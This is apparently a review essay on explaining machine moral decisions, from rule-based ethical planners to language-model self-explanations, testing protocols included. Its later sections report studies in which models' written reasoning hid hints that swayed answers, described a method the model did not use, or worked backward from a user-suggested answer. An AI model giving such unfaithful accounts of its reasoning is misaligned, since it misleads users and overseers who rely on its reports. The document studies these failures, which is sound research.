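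The method was also slow under double effect, where an explanation took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, though it explained the do-no-harm verdict on refraining very quickly. Even correct explanations can sound strange. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker about visiting a friend in hospital. "I came because visiting you does no harm" is a poor thing to tell the friend, who would hope that the visitor came because she cared. But if a robot's visit depended only on a do-no-harm rule, a warmer explanation would be unfaithful.

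### Asking about the other option

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that answers people's questions about why a robot plans to do one thing rather than another. In the paper's example, a planning program that follows the do-no-harm principle lets a train kill five people instead of diverting it towards one.

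1. The railway conductor asks why the program refrained from pulling the lever rather than pulling it, and chooses a principle for the comparison.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint: the new plan must include pulling the lever and satisfy the principle.
3. A planner looks for such a plan. Under do-no-harm there is none, so the system drops the principle and plans again with the lever pulled.
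4. The system extracts the reasons for the verdict on each plan, using a version of Lindner and Möllney's method.
5. It presents the two plans side by side. Refraining is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths, and pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the one death.

The conductor can then ask again under the utilitarian principle and learn that pulling the lever is permissible, because saving five lives is better than saving one. This helps users explore what different principles imply, but they may mistake a justification for an explanation of what the program did. The program refrained because of the do-no-harm rule, and the utilitarian principle had no influence on its decision. A system that lets users pick the principle should therefore always state which one the machine was using.

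Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations on 300 people recruited online. They excluded anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30, which left 245. Each participant read about the trolley problem with five people on one track and one on the other, then saw a robot's verdict on pulling the lever and the robot's reason for it.

| Principle | Verdict on pulling the lever | Reason |
|---|---|---|
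| Utilitarian | Permissible | Five saved lives are better than one. |
| Deontological (no inherently bad actions) | Permissible | Pulling a lever is not inherently bad. |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | The man's action would cause the one person's death. |

For each principle, one group got only this explanation, and another got a contrastive one that added the verdict and reason for refraining. The six groups had between 37 and 44 members. (The sizes in the paper add up to 242, not 245.)

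Participants then predicted how the same robot would judge a new case, in which a man can stop the trolley only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. They rated how likely the robot was to conclude that only pushing is ethical, that only refraining is, that both are, or that neither is.

The explanations affected these predictions (F(6, 944) = 33.45, p < 0.0001). People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing the man than people who had read either of the others. The utilitarian and deontological robots had both permitted pulling the lever, yet participants expected them to differ about pushing, so participants must have used the reasons and not just the verdicts. This comparison partly makes up for the lack of a group that saw a verdict without a reason.

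Contrastive explanations did not do significantly better. Krarup and colleagues single out two differences, with p-values of 0.065 and 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They still claim in their introduction that contrastive explanations are more effective in some circumstances, which the results don't establish. They suggest that people may have worked out the missing half of the comparison themselves.

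The study is also weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it seems. A utilitarian robot would approve of pushing the man, since the totals are the same. But what a deontological robot would do depends on the number its programmer gave to pushing people off bridges, and the explanation mentioned only levers. Participants probably assumed that the robot shared their own view that such a push is wrong. They would have been mistaken if its programmer had rated pushing as neutral.

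Every participant got a reason that matched the robot's supposed principle, so the study did not test the effect of a false one. The bridge case would be a good test, because there the man's death is the means of stopping the trolley. If the utilitarian robot had said that the death on the side track was only a side effect, participants would probably have expected it to refuse to push the man, even though it would push him.

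### Why the explanation should name the operative principle

A false moral reason can do practical harm. Suppose the operator of the first tunnel has a utilitarian machine but believes it will injure people only as a side effect. She recommends it to the operator of the second tunnel, where it uses a worker's lungs to open the doors. Her prediction fails because she has the wrong principle, even though her explanation fit every rescue she had seen.

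In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino argue that people can trust autonomous robots only if they know which ethical principles the robots apply and can predict how the robots will apply them. They also point out that a robot might compare so many consequences that its choice looks wrong to a person even though it is right by the robot's own principle. Without an explanation, that person cannot assess the choice.

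People also need to know the operative principle to correct a machine. In *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, Speith (2024) says that explanations can help people find the defect in a machine's moral reasoning when it produces unacceptable results. An engineer who objects to the injury in the second tunnel, and who thinks the machine already forbids harmful means, might look for a broken sensor or a mistake about the doors, but she would find neither.

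The last use of an explanation is to decide who is responsible, which Speith considers one of the main reasons for making machines explainable. Alaieri and Vellino think that if designers write a robot's ethical rules, the designers are responsible for those rules, and so is the owner if he or she knew of them. An operator who was falsely told that her machine never uses people as a means has not accepted a rule that allows it, and the false explanation also hides the designers' decision to include that rule.

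### A good justification instead

Babic and colleagues would instead ask whether people can give an acceptable ethical justification for how using a model distributes expected benefits and harms. This seems a good approach if the worker's family only wants to know whether it was right to start the fan.

But the distribution is the same in the first two tunnels, where one person is hurt and five survive. Anyone persuaded by the side-effect reason believes that how the harm comes about also matters. To find out whether the machine respects that distinction, she needs to know its principle or see how it behaves when the harm is a means. Someone who thinks only the distribution matters does not need the side-effect reason. She should defend the decision by comparing the totals, which is the faithful explanation for a utilitarian machine.

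Defenders of justification could reply that a justification has to cover everything the machine would do, not just one rescue. This stronger view excludes the side-effect reason for the utilitarian machine, since that reason is false in the second tunnel. But nobody can justify everything a machine would do without finding out what it would do. The machine's principle is the most direct source of that information, though thorough testing could provide much of it.

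In three experiments with 3,596 participants, *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* found that justifications for a robot's actions reduced moral disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. The paper defines a justification as an account of why the robot acted that also names the norms and values its action upheld.

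Faithfulness matters more when an explanation can win the trust of people who would have chosen differently. If a robot explains its choice by citing a norm that it really does prioritize, it may deserve some trust from those people because they know what to expect from it. If the robot has merely been given an attractive norm to cite, the same explanation could win their trust without justifying it.

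### Facts and weights

Even a perfect account of the ethical principle a machine applied leaves out much of how it reached its decision. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes systems that first convert sensor data into beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle", and only then reason about what to do. Testers can check that the machine makes the right choice for every possible set of beliefs, but this does not show that the beliefs are true. Dennis lists how to get the necessary information as an open question.

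In the tunnel, a camera might count five coats on a rack as five people. "Saving five people outweighs injuring one" would then faithfully describe the calculation, but the machine would have injured the worker without saving anyone. If a neural network does the counting, the methods for checking explanations of opaque models become relevant again.

People also choose the weights. If the worker's injury counted as −5 and his escape from injury as +5, the fan and its alternative would both total 0 in the first tunnel. The utilitarian machine would permit either, but the double effect machine would forbid the fan. An explanation can include the weights, but the formula doesn't show why someone chose 1 rather than 5. Lindner and Möllney's deontological principle permits pulling the lever because their model gives that action a value of zero. They note that a negative value would reverse the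 verdict.

A modelling decision can guarantee in advance that a reason will hold. HERA's models represent refraining as a separate action that appears in none of the mechanisms, so refraining can never cause anything in them. "Refraining does not cause the first person's death" is therefore a faithful reason for the verdict, but HERA would have reached the same conclusion about any death that someone failed to prevent. People who think letting someone die can be as bad as killing them would want to know this.

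Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that writing the models by hand is a limitation, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that a machine can't revise its causal model when circumstances change. As a partial remedy, Lindner and colleagues let a robot learn what people value. In their example, the robot has to choose between baking a cake and killing three people, with no initial information about whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. It starts with a 50% probability that the utilitarian principle permits baking. This stays at 50% after the robot sees someone praise a cake, because killing might still be better, but rises to 80% after it sees people condemn a death. A faithful explanation of the robot's choice would have to mention both observations as well as the principle, since the robot could have favoured killing under the same principle if it had observed something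 different.

### When a faithful explanation reveals a bad rule

A machine can apply its principle correctly and still do something indefensible. In one of HERA's test cases, an overloaded boat will sink with all four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this. Under HERA's definition of a cause, throwing him overboard does not cause his death, because he would drown anyway if the boat sank. This explanation is faithful, but few people would accept it, and it shows them that the definition needs revising.

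*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a real mistake in a simulated smart home. The program, which used the principle of double effect, could turn on the lights and try to evacuate the house. Its designers gave a value of −1 to having the lights on, because this uses electricity, and +10 to people being safe. They expected the program to turn on the lights and get everyone out if there was a fire at night.

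The machine did not evacuate the house. People needed the lights to see their way out, so a bad consequence (the use of electricity) was a means to a good one. Condition 4 forbade using it that way, even though the benefit was ten times as large as the harm.

"Evacuating a dark house is dangerous" would have been a true and plausible explanation, and residents might have accepted it and bought night lights. The faithful explanation, which nobody would accept, is that the program may not use electricity as a means of saving lives.

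It is less clear how to repair the program, and the designers could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to the evacuation. This changes the model but not the principle. It also shows that the program's judgment can depend heavily on how someone describes the lights.

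Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a machine's values in advance. Each part of the model looked reasonable, but they think many people would have missed what the parts implied together. In another project, they checked a robot that followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. They confirmed that it broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. This showed that the robot applied its rules correctly, but not that the rules were good.

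They therefore also test machines on specific situations where people agree on the right answer. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it would choose to evacuate in a fire, day or night, whatever else was true of the house.

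## Explaining decisions and moral judgments made by language models

Unlike a HERA machine, a language model such as ChatGPT contains no ethical principle written as a formula. Its developers may have trained it on written guidelines, but it calculates its answers using billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Yet if a user asks why it called an action wrong, it immediately gives a reason in fluent English. This self-explanation is much easier to get than a surrogate model or a counterfactual test, and usually more pleasant to read.

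### One process for the answer and the explanation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe the process with a short formula:

S₀ = the user's question

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ followed by M(Sₖ)

Here *M* is the model and *S* is all the text so far. The model takes the whole text, calculates one more token, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to read a partner's diary, the model answers "Yes", and the user asks why. The model then continues a text that contains the question, the answer and the request for a reason. MYCIN kept a record of the rules it had tried, but a language model has no such record to translate into English. A language model can also continue from an answer it would not have given. Danry and colleagues used this to make GPT-3 argue for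 both verdicts on the same headline.

A model's explanation of its own answer can still be faithful. When the model writes the explanation, it can use the intermediate results it calculated for the earlier text, which may contain some information about how it reached the answer. But developers mostly train models to write coherent and helpful text, and an explanation can be both without using that information.

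Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which often improves the answer. Because this reasoning comes first, it can't be an afterthought in the ordinary sense, but it may still fail to describe the calculation behind the answer. Levy and colleagues compare the model to someone who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses her memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. She would write down whatever helped her continue, perhaps in a private code, and leave out most of the work she did in her head. A visitor who read the board as an essay could easily misunderstand it.

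Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀, with C₀ = 1

A program that writes down 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 can then calculate the next number as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. It needs the earlier numbers, and changing any of them would change the result, but the list doesn't show the multiplication. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. This program would work just as well, but its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24.

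Whether written reasoning determines a model's answer and whether it describes how the model reached that answer are separate questions. A tester can investigate the first by changing a step in the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the step probably made no difference. If the answer changes, the step mattered, but the model may have used it in a way its wording doesn't suggest.

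Levy and colleagues go further and state that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. They cite studies in which models ignored details of their own reasoning, and others in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately. These studies are good evidence that reasoning text can be unfaithful, but they do not show that it always is.

### Cues that the explanation leaves out

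Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a particular answer. In some prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). In others, the user suggested an answer. When the cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers almost never mentioned the cue.

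These models are now very old, and they were not trained specifically to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, therefore tested two models with that training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each model the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude's reasoning did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that did, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

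Both tests detect omissions. A third study from 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found an explanation that described the wrong method. The study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum, while another worked out that it ended in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

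The explanation describes a correct way to add and would convince a teacher. Changing the numbers in the question would probably not reveal that the model used a different method, because both methods give the right sum. The researchers found the difference only by examining the model's internal components.

In another example from that study, a user asked the model to do a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, and suggested an answer. The model could not work out the cosine, so it worked backward from the suggested answer and wrote down the intermediate value that would lead to it. The suggested answer determined the reasoning, even though the reasoning appeared before the answer in the model's response.

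According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), tests with planted cues work only when models fall for the cues, and better models do so less often. If a model ignores a cue, such as a professor's opinion, the tester has nothing to measure, although the model's explanations of other decisions may be no more faithful than before. The written reasoning of some newer models may also be harder for people to monitor.

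### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues base their four-step test on the idea that a good explanation should help people predict a model's answers in similar cases. For example, if a model explains why it thinks a patient has heart disease, an observer should be better able to predict what it will say about a similar patient.

1. The model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
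2. The researchers pick a second case from the same data that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer to it and the second case, and predicts how the first model will judge the second case. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
4. The first model judges the second case, and the researchers check both predictions.

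The improvement in accuracy would be hard to compare across tasks, because a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can't improve much. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor gets 800 of 1,000 cases right without explanations and 860 with them. Its accuracy rises by 6 percentage points, and the normalized gain is 60/200, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean they reduced accuracy.

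The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. They averaged the results from five predictors. Explanations from every model helped the predictors, with normalized gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The result also held when the predictors got the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users.

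One objection is that any sensible explanation might help, even one from someone who didn't know how the model worked. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from an outsider's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
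| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some differences don't match the columns exactly because of rounding.)

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the advantage could come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering, which the outsider never saw. But the Gemma models don't write such reasoning, and their own explanations still did slightly better. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged information about themselves.

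The table also shows that the outsiders' explanations provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was something another capable model could have guessed from the case and the answer.

Even the best explanations left about two thirds of the predictors' mistakes uncorrected. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable because the models' answers vary randomly, but most had other causes. The researchers estimated that a perfect predictor would reach a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, whereas the actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%.

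Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. In the ten models for which they list results, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, most often with the smallest models. In predictions of people's income, explanations were more often misleading when the second person's level of education or occupation differed from the first's, but not when their sex, race or age did, so the failures did not look like attempts to hide prejudice.

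A false explanation can do as well on this measure as a true one. In the example of 36 plus 59, someone who was told that the model carries the 1 could predict its sums very well, even though the explanation is false. A high gain indicates that an explanation conveys which facts affect the answer and in which direction, which may be enough for a patient who wants to know whether her age mattered. It doesn't show that the model went through the steps described.

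### How much credit a self-explanation deserves

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call language models' explanations of their own answers "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They question the faithfulness because a model has no access to the process that generated its answer, because asking for an explanation can change the decision it is supposed to explain, and because models may flatter the user or make things up.

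The first reason now seems too strong. If models had no access to their own decision process, their explanations should not have beaten the outsiders' in all five families. But the advantage is small, so it supports only limited access. The second reason matters for anyone designing a test, because a model that has to explain itself first may give a different verdict.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the usual tests. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the text it is given, so that it still calls a review negative after a tester has deleted every negative word. A tester can deal with the first two problems by repeating each case and measuring how much the answers normally vary. The third is often a valid test result. If the explanation cited the negative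 words but the model gives the same verdict without them, the explanation is in doubt, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out.

Some researchers suggest that people should evaluate self-explanations as arguments. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to her. This is sensible because she can check the evidence against the patient's records, regardless of why the model mentioned it. But it would not help an engineer find out why the model missed a tumour. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is true of the engineer, but the doctor can sometimes do so safely.

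In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) discusses language models that explain people's decisions, but his argument also applies to models that explain their own. He distinguishes between predicting a decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. He thinks researchers too often credit a system with explaining a decision when it has only predicted the decision and then made up a plausible rationale. To earn that credit, an explanation has to pass a test that a system that only makes up plausible rationales would fail.

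The comparison with outsiders comes close to such a test, because an outsider that knows only the case and the answer has to make up a plausible explanation. By Wang's standard, the gains of about 30% show that self-explanations are useful for prediction, but only the additional 1.7 to 4.3 points are evidence that they draw on something about the model itself.

### Two meanings of a model's principle

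Moral judgments raise a further difficulty, because it is unclear what a faithful explanation of them would have to name. In a HERA machine, the coded principle both predicts the verdicts and produces them. With a language model, "the principle that drives the decision" can mean two things:

- the rule that best predicts the model's verdicts across many cases
- the internal process that causes the verdicts.

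Suppose a model judges 100 stories about broken promises, and 96 of its verdicts fit the rule that breaking a promise is wrong unless it prevents serious harm. The rule is a good summary of what the model does, but the model may be responding to alarming words such as "bleeding" and "screamed", which appear in most of the stories about serious harm. Both accounts fit the 96 verdicts. They predict different verdicts for a story in which a man misses a friend's wedding because a neighbour needs insulin by noon, if the story mentions this briefly and in neutral words. The rule implies that he did nothing wrong, whereas a model that depends on alarming words might condemn him.

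Such cases can rule out a bad account but can't always confirm a good one, because a model could follow the rule in every story anyone thinks of and still reach its verdicts in an unexpected way, as Claude did with its sum. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes a related worry, which it attributes to Haas and colleagues, that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

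In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the internal process directly. They used 14 fairly small models and 227 pairs of short phrases, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. One phrase in each pair was worse than the other, either morally or by another standard such as manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the purpose of the pairs rated them to confirm this.

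The researchers focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase to the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed. In each model, they had already identified the ten heads that seemed most important for moral verdicts. These heads were just as important for the other standards. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs, was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the prompt contained the word "morally", and 0.90 when it didn't.

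Removing the heads reduced the difference between the models' ratings of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37% to 39% on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an independent set of moral questions. Removing ten random heads reduced it by only 1% to 3%.

The explanation "mocking a child is wrong because it harms someone" might predict a model's verdicts very well, even though much of the process behind them is also used to judge rude remarks and ugly murals. The explanation could still be true, because this general process may well be responding to the harm. But it would be a mistake to conclude that these 14 models have a separate moral faculty.

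The models contained information about which standard applied. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they ranked the right standard first 81% to 92% of the time. But removing this information from eight of the models weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of them. A model may therefore correctly label a question as moral even though the label contributes little to its verdict.

Someone who only wants to anticipate a model's advice needs the first kind of principle, but a developer who wants to correct it also needs the second. If she weakened the ten heads to stop the model from condemning harmless behaviour, its judgments about manners and evidence would probably change too.

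### Changing one feature of a moral case

In one dilemma from Mayne and colleagues, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve into the men.

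If the principle had determined the first decision, the model should have gone straight again. Both decisions fit a rule of saving the women, but the explanation did not mention gender. GPT-5.2 answered each version only once, so the reversal could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance less likely, but repeating both versions would test this.

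Explanations also helped least on moral dilemmas. The average normalized gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predictions of diabetes. An observer who read a model's moral reasons avoided only about one in seventeen of the mistakes she would otherwise have made in predicting its next verdict. Mayne and colleagues cite earlier research by Matton and colleagues that also found models less faithful on ethical questions.

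van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used more ordinary conflicts. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each post in several ways that were meant to keep the conflict the same, and two reviewers agreed that it had done so in all of the 100 posts they checked. Four other models judged who was at fault.

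| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A sentence that presents someone in a better or worse light | 10.8% |
| The narrative viewpoint | 24.3% |

Trivial edits to a story changed the models' judgments no more than asking again did, which is reassuring. Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect, even though rewriting a story in the third person doesn't change what anyone did.

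In one post, a man describes how he questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea even though caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Claude 3.7's explanation called him "paternalistic", and Qwen 2.5's called him "judgmental and unsupportive". Both explanations criticize how he treated his girlfriend, but only his closing sentence had changed.

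The quoted reasons are at least incomplete, because they omit the fact that the man could have been cleared if he had changed his final sentence. But they aren't necessarily unfaithful. A man who is sure he did nothing wrong may seem more judgmental than one who wonders whether he did, so the new sentence could have affected the verdict through the trait the explanation names.

The order of verdict and explanation mattered about as much as the viewpoint. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of the verdicts on unaltered posts changed. This supports Herrewijnen and colleagues' warning that asking for reasons can alter a decision. An explanation obtained that way may be faithful to the new verdict, but it can't explain the verdict the model gives without explaining first.

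Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, found that the moral theory a model cites also depends on whether it gives its reasons before or after answering. On more than 600 trolley problems, the reasoning that models wrote before answering tended to appeal to duties, while the explanations they gave afterwards appealed much more to consequences. If a model cites a duty before a verdict and the number of lives saved after it, at least one of the two accounts leaves something out. The later account may in effect be designed for the reader, much as people look for presentable reasons after a quick moral judgment.

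A language model's moral judgment sometimes barely changes when a change to the scenario ought to alter it. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, people gave an average moral rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When "things for themselves" became "food for their children", people's average rating fell to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. This is one of the more striking of the 30 scenarios, and the model is small and dated. But if it had explained its second rating by saying that it had considered the children, there would be good reason to doubt that explanation.

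*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which eight models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. Irrelevant changes to a case often altered how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This stability is some evidence against the idea that models make up their moral reasons at random. It doesn't show that the listed features determine the verdicts, since a model could give the same list whatever it decided.

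People can't be relied on to tell a faithful explanation from a merely persuasive one by reading it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that readers of a model's moral reasoning were worse at detecting omissions than contradictions or invented facts. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found a mistake. A missing cue is an omission, so readers are especially likely to overlook it.

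### Judging a moral explanation with paired cases

A tester can adapt the counterfactual test to moral verdicts by giving the model pairs of cases that differ in one feature and checking whether its judgments match its explanation.

1. Before running anything, write down what the explanation implies. "He was wrong because his friend was left without help" implies that the verdict should soften if somebody else helped.
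2. Write a version of the case that changes the feature the explanation names. Then write versions that change features it doesn't name but that might matter, such as the person's gender or the narrative viewpoint.
3. Ask other people to check the pairs without telling them the expected result. They should confirm that only the intended feature differs, and say whether it is morally relevant.
4. Run each version many times, each time in a new conversation. Otherwise the model may repeat its earlier verdict just to stay consistent. Keep the instructions the same, including whether the verdict or the explanation comes first.
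5. Run the original again as a control.
6. Compare both the verdicts and the reasons.

The control is needed when comparing reasons as well as verdicts. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) compared explanations of identical decisions about people with different names. It tested whether the size of the difference, for example in the number of words, was greater than zero. Two texts rarely have exactly the same length, so the difference will nearly always be greater than zero, and the paper's very small p-values provide little evidence of bias. A more informative test would compare these differences with those between two explanations for the same name.

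Suppose the story is about Sam, who promised to help a friend move house but stayed at home to watch a film. Nobody else came to help. The model calls Sam's behaviour wrong because his friend was left without help. The tester runs each version 20 times. (The story and the results are imaginary.)

| Version | Runs in which the model called Sam wrong |
|---|---|
| Original: Sam promised, nobody else came | 18 of 20 |
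| Original, run again | 17 of 20 |
| Sam promised, two other friends came | 17 of 20 |
| Sam said only that he might come, nobody else came | 5 of 20 |
| Sam said only that he might come, two other friends came | 4 of 20 |
| Original, but Sam tells the story himself | 9 of 20 |

The reason given in the model's explanation is a good one, but it made almost no difference to the verdict. Changing whether anyone else came altered the verdict in one run out of 20, no more than repeating the original did, while changing the promise altered it in 13. The viewpoint also had a large effect, although the explanation did not mention it and most people would not accept it as a moral reason.

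The fourth and fifth versions test whether either factor alone would have been enough, as in Shanklin and colleagues' credit model. If the model had judged Sam wrong in 16 of the 20 runs where he made no promise and nobody came, the friend's lack of help would have been a real reason for the verdict, and the explanation only incomplete.

The reasons that accompany each version provide further evidence.

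| Verdict | Stated reasons | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Name the changed feature | The explanation is probably faithful about that feature. |
| Changes | Name only things that stayed the same | The explanation leaves out something that mattered. |
| Stays the same | Said that the changed feature was decisive | The reason made no difference, or another one was enough without it. |
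| Stays the same | Change anyway | The reasons may depend on the wording more than the verdict does. |

For the last row, the tester can borrow an idea from a study of language models that compare two summaries of a text, one written by a language model and the other made of passages extracted by a traditional program. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) labels each summary with the wrong source and looks at the cases where the verdict is the same as without labels. If the explanation now praises different qualities, it has followed the label, because the summaries haven't changed. The study also uses a placebo, an impressive badge that carries no information. In a moral case, the equivalent might be a remark that an ethics committee has reviewed the story.

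Some features need to be disguised more carefully in tests. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave models 100 everyday dilemmas and either stated a person's gender and race or made the model work them out from a logic puzzle. With the hardest puzzles, decisions that turned against the person became 4.4 percentage points more common on average, while decisions that turned in the person's favour rose by 0.9 points. The shift remained when they counted only puzzles that the models had solved. A few models, including GPT-4o, shifted the other way.

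A tester who only changes "man" to "woman" might therefore miss a bias, because the explicit label prompts the model to be careful. She should also test cases that convey gender indirectly. If those cases are harder to read, she needs an equally difficult control about something irrelevant, so that she doesn't mistake the effect of the difficulty for prejudice.

One story about Sam is not enough to establish a principle. The tester should write new stories about promises, ask people to predict the model's verdicts with and without its explanation, and calculate the normalized gain. She should include stories in which rival principles give different verdicts, such as one where Sam helps someone in greater need by breaking a promise. If "Sam broke a promise" predicts the new verdicts well, she has found a principle in the first sense. To find out how the model reaches those verdicts, she would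 have to examine its internal components, as Liga and colleagues did.
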